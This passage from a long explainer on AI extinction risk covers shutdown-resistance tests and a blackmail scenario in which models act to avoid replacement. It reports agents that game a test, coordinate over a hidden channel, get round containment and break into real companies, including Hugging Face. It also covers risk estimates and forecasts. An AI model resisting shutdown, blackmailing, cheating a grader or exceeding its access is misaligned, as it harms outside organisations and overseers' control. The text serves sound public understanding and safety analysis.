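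Even a working off switch is useful only if somebody is prepared to press it. A payments company that sees a 1 per cent chance that its system is misbehaving badly might hesitate to stop it, because doing so would certainly lose a day's business. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for decades after doctors first warned about it, and an AI system, unlike petrol, might be able to argue against being withdrawn.

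The first checkpoint is the most promising, according to Swoboda and colleagues. "Don't build one" would certainly work if everyone followed it. But they doubt whether developers could tell when they were about to build such a system, since new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly, and whether competitors would all agree to stop. They point out that when an open letter in 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, none did. That is some evidence of how companies respond to a letter, but weaker evidence of what they would do after a serious accident.

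Schmidt had changed his mind by 2023, when he called AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use. People who campaign for a ban on superintelligence fully agree with Pinker's advice but don't think anyone is following it.

### Shutdown tests

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested whether models would let a computer shut down in the middle of a task. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems. After the third, a warning appeared that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Palisade instructed each model to allow this.

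TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports that OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models that Palisade tested never interfered. Models resisted more often when Palisade left out the instruction to allow the shutdown.

Headlines made this sound like consistent disobedience. Live Science's *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down* ended with "and it refused", though o3 had complied in 93 of 100 runs. The smaller differences between models also mean little. A model that interferes 1 per cent of the time has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 100 runs without interfering, so o4-mini's single case doesn't show that it was worse than other companies' models.

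The test looks much like the coffee robot, since shutting down would have stopped the model from finishing its problems. But the model may simply have had conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown. In July 2025 two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated the experiment with wording that made clear the shutdown took priority, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the models had been confused about what people wanted.

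Palisade then ran a larger set of tests and published the results that September in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. Clearer and more emphatic instructions greatly reduced interference with shutdown, but some models still interfered sometimes, even when explicitly told not to. In the worst combination of model and wording, the rate reached 97 per cent. Models also interfered more when the wording suggested that their own survival was at stake, which fits the idea that they were imitating a role from their training text.

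So unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Whatever the explanation, the stakes in these tests were lower than they sound, because the shutdown would have affected only the computer the model was using for its task. The model itself ran on its developer's servers, and nothing it did to that computer could have kept it running there.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested whether models would act against the company using them if the company threatened to replace them or changed its goals. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

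An obvious objection is that the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers could be following the familiar story. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, and it knew of no similar case in real use. It also ran a version in which Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was a test. The model used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test. That counts against the idea that it was only acting out a story, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not reliably show what causes its behaviour.

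These rates come from scenarios that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't show how often it happens in an office. A short, fair summary for a listener would be: "In one test, an OpenAI model was told to let the computer it was working on shut down, and it interfered 7 times in 100. When other researchers made the instructions clearer, it stopped interfering, and people still argue about what that means."

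## Using real incidents as examples

In the shutdown tests, the only thing at risk was a computer that researchers had set up for the purpose. In July 2026, AI agents taking a test broke into the systems of a real company that had no part in it. People who explain AI risk used to rely on analogies and thought experiments, such as those about ants and coffee-fetching robots, but they can now describe a real incident.

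A real case also avoids the biggest fault in the comparisons with ants and gorillas, which is that those animals had no influence on what humans became. OpenAI built and trained the agents in this incident, and it had tried to confine them. Listeners can also check the story for themselves, which they can't do with a hypothetical such as Hawking's anthill.

Vivid details can make the whole argument seem proved. Someone who hears that 700 AI agents attacked a company may conclude that extinction is coming, though the attack is evidence for only parts of the argument. Accounts of recent events also change. OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the attack on 21 July and has since added to its statement, so anyone describing the attack should say how recent their version is.

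### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Two reports from 26 August give detailed accounts. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

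Each agent had to obtain secret data, called a flag, by attacking a program through one particular weakness. For some programs this was impossible, which the test's designers hadn't intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents from communicating, but they found they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied them with software. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, and they copied some of its private code and a limited amount of internal data.

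| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave one another notes on the server, and a team at OpenAI notices one doing so |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a test in which agents are misusing the server, and they decide that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its tests |
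| 8 July | Agents find a new way to leave messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible |

How common the behaviour was depends on which agents you count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the 1,200 that exchanged messages were at most about 6 per cent of them. But of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent joined the attack. Giving only one of these figures can make the behaviour sound either rare or almost universal.

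### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended weakness. They could have handed it in, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic marker would check how they had obtained it. They therefore set out to fool the marker, and hoped that records of other attempts, stored at Hugging Face, would show how it worked.

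OpenAI wasn't running any such check. The agents attacked a company to get round an obstacle that didn't exist.

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the marker, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 of them seemed to be motivated mainly by the marker, and about 30 by solutions or records.

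These numbers are rough. The two motives are hard to tell apart, and the researchers had little time to check the work of the AI model they used to sort the agents' written reasoning. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack. An explainer can claim little more than "They seemed mainly to want to know how the test was marked."

### What the case shows about the five premises

| Premise | What the case supports | What it doesn't show |
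|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a long attack | That AI plans and acts better than people in most fields |
| Agency | Agents can work for days and divide up the labour, with nobody checking each step | That they have aims that outlast the test |
| Mismatch | Agents can do harm that nobody intended, without hating anyone | That their goals threaten human welfare in general |
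| Power | Agents can get into a real company's systems | That they would defeat people who were determined to stop them |
| No correction in time | A leading developer can miss repeated warnings | That people were unable to stop the agents |

The case is most useful for explaining the premise about mismatch. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents hadn't misread a vague request either, since their instructions told them to use only the intended weakness.

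OpenAI traced part of the cause to training. In one earlier task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The section on goals describes this mechanism, in which training reinforces whatever passes the test.

The case is also relevant to the hope that a clever system would know what we meant. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts very rarely changed what they did. One agent did call the attack malicious and refuse to take part.

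The agents' goals are less clear. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. That doesn't fit the simple picture of a system that only tries to raise its own score. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating carried over from training in which its models worked in teams. A more worried reader might see this as loyalty among AI systems that nobody asked for. But the agents were working together to cheat on a test, and the investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

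The case adds to the evidence about power from tests on simulated networks, because Hugging Face had staff who could throw an intruder out and simulated networks may not. The agents went from running commands on one of the company's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and the company locked them out the next day. OpenAI writes that the agents completed their objectives, but Wijk and colleagues found that they never managed to fool the marker in the period under study. None of this requires superhuman ability, since human criminals break into companies too.

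The evidence on correction is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the failures. Staff looked into the agents' use of the server on 27 June, but OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 23 days later. During that time it restarted the tests, and the agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems.

But people did stop them. OpenAI shut down the test on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by the 25th. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents just wrote that they would wait for it to come back. Luck may have helped, because the 11 agents that had done most to coordinate the attack had all stopped running by early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

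A sceptic can say that people caught the problem while it was small, and someone more worried can say that they caught it only after it had reached another company. Both are right, but they disagree about whether the next failure will be as easy to recover from.

### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs, or about one in 23,500.

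Anthropic had told the models to attack a fictional target and that they had no internet access. Through a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, they did have access. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
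- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software in a public library of code, and 15 real systems ran it. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

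Most of this is poor evidence of misaligned goals. The models were doing roughly what Anthropic had asked, but acting on a false belief they got from Anthropic. In Shah and colleagues' terms, this was closer to a mistake, like the system that overloads a power line because nobody told it about the repair. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because it kept going after it had recognised the facts. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped, but Anthropic itself warns against concluding much from three separate incidents, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

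The third case concerns Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model under evaluation got into non-public Medicare statistics while searching for answers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address. OpenAI says the model didn't reach any personal health records.

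The Medicare case is a better example of how a breach can go unnoticed than of how powerful AI is. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI sent its email twelve weeks after the breach, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without it. The company had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age's later article *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too.

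### Whether these are ordinary security failures

Many security specialists would say these stories are about careless companies. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to significant gaps in how OpenAI monitored its tests. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, let a test continue after staff found its agents misusing a server, and restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of that server. Any company that ran its security this way could expect trouble, even without AI.

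This objection is right about what would have prevented the harm, but it explains only how the agents were able to get out, not why they used the opportunity. If a bank leaves its vault open and a cleaner takes the money, the bank has both a security problem and a dishonest cleaner. The agent that refused to join the attack had the same opportunity as the agents that joined. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reports that OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

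People could also fail to correct a dangerous system in time through ordinary carelessness. The fifth premise can hold even if the AI system never outwits the people monitoring it, because they might see an alert and decide to carry on.

The sceptic's best answer is that such failures are ordinary and can be fixed by ordinary means. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into systems they weren't authorised to access. It also says that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These are OpenAI's own early measurements, made after it knew what to look for. Even so, limiting each program's access and monitoring what it does are precautions of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and the incident gives no reason to think that they can't work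 on present systems. Whether they would work on much more capable systems is part of the longstanding disagreement about power.

### "Rogue", "escaped" and other errors in retelling

"Rogue" is the most popular word for these agents. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) refers to OpenAI's "rogue models", and Information Age has "rogue agents" in a headline. The word is acceptable as a label for agents that broke the rules, but saying that they attacked because they went rogue only restates what they did. It also suggests that the agents were rebelling, when they were trying to get a good mark.

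The word "escaped" can mislead in a different way. OpenAI's agents got round the controls on their internet access, which security engineers would call an escape, but they were still running in OpenAI's test environment and sending commands out from there. A listener may instead picture a program that has left OpenAI's computers and now runs somewhere else on the internet.

Even the engineers' sense is wrong for Anthropic's models, which, by the company's account, used a connection somebody had left open and never deliberately tried to escape. *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) opens by saying that the models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment. The article explains the misconfiguration a few paragraphs later, but a reader who stops at the first sentence will think the models broke out.

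The article also says that none of the three organisations had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's post says this in one place, but in another it says only that the two organisations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed, and that the company was still trying to contact the third. So checking the primary account is necessary but may not settle everything. Companies also have reasons to describe their own failures favourably, and Nolan notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Speakers should tell listeners which parts are records of what happened and which are the company's opinion of it.

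Some retellings make the agents sound too innocent. In July, Fortune wrote in a heading that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Wijk and colleagues later found agents writing that they had permission to attack only the test's own target. Other retellings make the harm sound worse than it was. For instance, "AI hacked Medicare" will make most people think of stolen medical records.

A later section reports how a focus group responded to the Hugging Face story. The story can be told without these errors in as few as four sentences: "In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. About 700 agents that were supposed to be working separately contacted one another and broke into another company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was marked so that they could cheat. They didn't hate anyone, and many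 had written that this was outside their task, but they did it anyway. People stopped them, after OpenAI had missed several warnings, and people still disagree about how much of the blame belongs to the AI and how much to poor security."

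## Saying how likely it is and how soon

Once listeners have followed the argument, they usually ask how likely the disaster is and when it might happen. There are no past cases to count, so the available figures are opinions, and they range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. If an explainer says only "ten per cent", listeners can easily remember the figure but will find it hard to judge.

### Multiplying the premises

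One way to estimate how likely the risk is is to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true, and multiply the probabilities together. Carlsmith did this for the period up to 2070 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (April 2021).

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build highly capable AI agents at a bearable cost | 65% | 65% |
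| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds this to 5 per cent and would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the steps. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

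A listener can replace any of these numbers with their own. Someone who trusts developers to make safe systems might cut the third number from 40 to 10 per cent, which lowers the overall estimate to 1.3 per cent. Someone who thinks safety is much harder than Carlsmith did might raise the third number to 80 per cent, which brings the estimate to 10.3 per cent.

News about what AI can do affects the total less than people might expect. If you're certain of the first two steps and keep Carlsmith's other figures, you get 9.9 per cent. So anyone whose estimate is far above that must also be more pessimistic than he was in 2021 about safety or about people's ability to recover, or must have other routes to disaster in mind. (Rapid progress could be a reason for that pessimism, since it leaves less time to fix things.)

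Yudkowsky calls the flaw in this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to call anything more than about 90 per cent likely, so dividing a forecast into more steps makes it look less likely. Ten steps at 90 per cent each give 35 per cent, but if the right figure for each step was 99 per cent, the answer should have been 90 per cent. Carlsmith tried using only three steps (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and still got about 5 per cent, though he admits that he was used to thinking in six steps by then. He also points out that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, so the product is a lower bound.

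Multiplying probabilities can just as easily make disaster look likely. Suppose a pessimist lists four things that must all go right: researchers find a way to make AI safe, every leading company uses it, nobody steals an unsafe model, and governments enforce the rules. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance that all four go right is 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance of disaster. The listener should ask whether each of the four is necessary, just as they should with Carlsmith's six.

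A more basic objection is that the inputs are guesses, so multiplying them only produces another guess. Carlsmith agrees. When he put low and high values into the six steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He adds that most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, which probably affects his judgment. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right.

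### Asking AI researchers

The other common source is surveys of researchers. AI Impacts has run the best-known series since 2016. It asks researchers for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Of these, 1,321 answered the question with this wording, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5 per cent and their mean as 16.2 per cent.

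AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the median had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least a 25 per cent chance.

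The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points, so it would be misleading to say that researchers had become twice as worried. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a few of them moving from 5 to 10 can double the median.

Newspapers have made other mistakes with these figures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 round all claimed, in some form, that researchers see a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the survey question also covered futures in which people survive but are left powerless, and 5 per cent was the middle answer from a group that disagreed widely.

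Sceptics have good reasons to distrust the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record in predicting AGI, so nobody can check whether their "10 per cent" events happen 10 per cent of the time. People who know how to train a model aren't necessarily good at forecasting what society will do with it. Answers also depend on the wording. The answer was 2042 when AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when it asked when every occupation could be automated. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

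AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, got answers from 10 per cent of them, and analysed 1,580 responses. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, which would skew the results. In a discussion of the 2023 round under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano considered what would happen if they were three times as likely to reply as others. If the same were true of the newer survey, the share of researchers who give at least a 10 per cent chance would fall from 51 per cent, but it would still be about 26 per cent.

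A self-selected audience can give very different estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

The survey doesn't show that extinction is what researchers worry about most, either. In another study, mentioned in Portfolio, only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and, without contradicting themselves, worry mostly about faked videos.

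### Estimates from well-known people

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several better-known researchers then gave their own figures. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three others.

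| Who | Chance of human extinction | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, which he called not unreasonable | Within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Reportedly 70% | Within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

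These figures can't be averaged, because they are estimates of different things. Williams's 70 per cent applies only if nobody slows down, so he could think the actual risk is much lower. The period an estimate covers matters as much as its conditions. Spread evenly, Hinton's 10 per cent within a decade is about 1 per cent a year, while Carlsmith's original 5 per cent by 2070 is about 0.1 per cent a year. Hinton's total is therefore twice Carlsmith's, but his yearly risk is about ten times as high. Anyone quoting Hinton's 10 per cent should also quote his remark that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

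The full range of estimates is wider still. LeCun has said that AI is less likely to wipe people out than an asteroid is, while Yampolskiy has given figures above 99 per cent. Others avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. One listener will take "meaningful" to be 2 per cent and another 40, even though the word sounds more careful than a percentage.

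Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a company that says its product might end the world is also saying that the product is very powerful. Safety charities also have a financial reason to stress the risk, because they need donors who believe in it. But a company facing regulation would like people to think its products are safe. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". His resignation makes it easier to believe that his own fear is sincere, but it doesn't make him a better forecaster.

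Explainers should also check what kind of disaster a figure refers to. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. This sounds far worse than the other surveys because losses of $100 billion would count as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina cost more than that, about $160 billion by Carlsmith's figure.

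Asking a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't help much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The answers were roughly 10%, but the models learned from text that includes AI researchers' own estimates, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

### Whether it is too far away to worry about

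In Field's survey, 42 per cent of experts agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. They may be right that it is far away, but it is much harder to be confident of that now than a few years ago. The usual evidence is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) that a model completes half the time. The figures up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last is from The Information, as repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

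| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

Researchers answered the latest AI Impacts survey in the month OpenAI released o1. The horizon has since become 60 times as long, counting a working week as 40 hours, so their forecasts of 2042 and 2098 don't reflect most of the progress in the table.

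The recent measurements are very rough. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more. With so few long tasks, METR can tell that a model is beyond the test's range but not how far beyond.

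In November 2026, METR replaced this test with an updated one, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. (The last row of the table comes from this newer test, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.) The models did much worse on the tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff didn't find a single one useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

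A time horizon of a week means that the model succeeds half the time at self-contained tasks that take a person a week and whose results are easy to check. Listeners often think it means that the model can do a person's job for a week, but most jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and work whose quality people argue about.

OpenAI's figures on its own research give some idea of the difference. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A horizon of a few hours at work is less than a tenth of a working week. But the agents' success rate on those tasks was only 23 per cent in March, so performance on real work is improving as well.

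In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam uses data of this kind to argue that famous forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do. He names METR's chart and *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems soon take over the work of improving AI. He says that, at an 80 per cent success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either would predict.

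METR's own investigation of Anthropic, published the same month, supports the opposite conclusion. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks and found, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the acceleration seems to come from using AI in the research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He says a simple extrapolation of the trend puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away.

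The public can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's objection therefore applies to the Anthropic report too, and a listener has no good way yet to decide between the two pictures.

These trends are easy to extend, but the resulting forecasts are risky. If a one-week horizon doubles every four months, it reaches eight weeks after a year and 64 weeks after two. That calculation doesn't measure judgment, and the doubling could slow down. LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus have long argued that today's language models won't reach human-level intelligence without new ideas. Others expect large changes at a slower pace. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median member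 of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel thinks that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". Portfolio notes that the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

People have often misquoted a figure from the same panel. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. These are different claims, because an expert who was certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would say so would also be certain that most of the panel would not. The institute corrected the wording after a critic noticed the error.

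A listener who expects superintelligence in 2060 still needs a reason to think that preparation can wait. Carlsmith compares AI risk to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about global warming by the 1980s, but the world still hasn't solved it. A sceptic can answer that work done too early is often wasted. For example, nobody in 1960 could have written useful safety rules for a language model. This is a good argument about which work to do now, but it gets weaker as the systems people worry about come to resemble existing ones.

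### A late date is not a low probability

People often confuse "it won't happen for fifty years" with "it probably won't happen". Suppose that Ana expects superintelligence in 2030 and thinks it has a 2 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Ben expects it in 2080 and thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If someone asks them how likely such a disaster is before 2070, Ana will give the higher number, even though Ben is far more pessimistic about the technology.

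In Carlsmith's calculation, the date mainly affects the first step, which is the chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070. If you put that chance at only 20 per cent and change nothing else, the total falls from 5.1 to 1.6 per cent. But the chance of catastrophe *if* they can be built stays at 7.9 per cent. A delay would give people time to lower that chance, though they might not use the time well.

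It helps to ask a listener two questions: "When do you think advanced AI might be built?" and "If it is built, how likely is it to go badly?" LeCun expects machines to match people eventually but thinks their designers can keep them under control, so showing him METR's chart wouldn't answer his objection.

### Whether a tiny chance would justify anything

Some critics think that talk of extinction relies on a trick of arithmetic. If the loss is big enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives a large number, and then almost any sacrifice seems worthwhile. Suppose that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future and that a project has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them. Multiplying the two gives an expected 10,000 lives saved, which would rank the project above many hospitals.

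Yudkowsky named cases like this "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 online post, and Bostrom turned the idea into a short dialogue in 2009. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. The mugger can always name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet, however little Pascal trusts him. Nearly everyone agrees that this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but philosophers disagree about where.

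People who worry about AI usually reply that the chances they have in mind aren't tiny. A 5 per cent chance of extinction within a lifetime is higher than many risks people already pay to reduce, such as the chance of their house burning down. The argument also works without counting quadrillions of future people. For the 8 billion people alive today, a 5 per cent chance of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 per cent chance amounts to 8 million.

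This is a good reply to someone who accepts that the risk is a few per cent. It won't satisfy someone who thinks the 5 per cent was made up, because to them the mugger has just named a larger probability instead of a larger reward. The explainer then has to go back to the premises and say why each one deserves more than a tiny probability, and if they can't, the critic is right.

Even if the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the chance that one donation or one new law prevents it may be one in a million. Such a small chance can still justify acting, just as people have reasons to vote even though a single vote is very unlikely to decide an election. But a person has to argue that the particular action is worth taking, as well as that the risk is real.

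A large risk also doesn't justify every action. Research is relatively cheap. Stopping AI development altogether would be much more expensive and might mean losing medicines that AI would have helped to invent, and some ways of enforcing a ban could start a war. Someone can believe the 5 per cent figure and support the research but not the ban. They would be weighing the size of the risk and how much each measure reduces it against the measure's expense and harms, as people do with floods and fires.

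### Putting the answer in a sentence

A listener who asks for a number deserves one, along with its source and its weaknesses. If they ask about the date, an explainer could say, "In a 2024 survey, AI researchers' middle guess for when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their middle guess on a similar question about jobs was 2098, and AI has improved a great deal since they answered." If they ask about the risk, the explainer could say, "In the same survey, about half the researchers put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power below 10 per cent, and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. But only one in ten of the people invited replied, and nobody has a record of getting forecasts like this right."

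## Answering that the warning distracts from present harms

A listener can find the whole argument plausible and still want people to stop raising it. Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, came close to this position in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. He called some of the letter's questions ridiculous. But in a tweet that Techdirt quotes, he also wrote that "these are valid long-term concerns" and that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

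This listener objects to the effect the argument has when people repeat it, so going through the five premises again won't answer the objection. More than a third of the doubters in Rethink Priorities' survey said that other things mattered more, though many of them meant climate change rather than other harms from AI.

### The case against raising the subject

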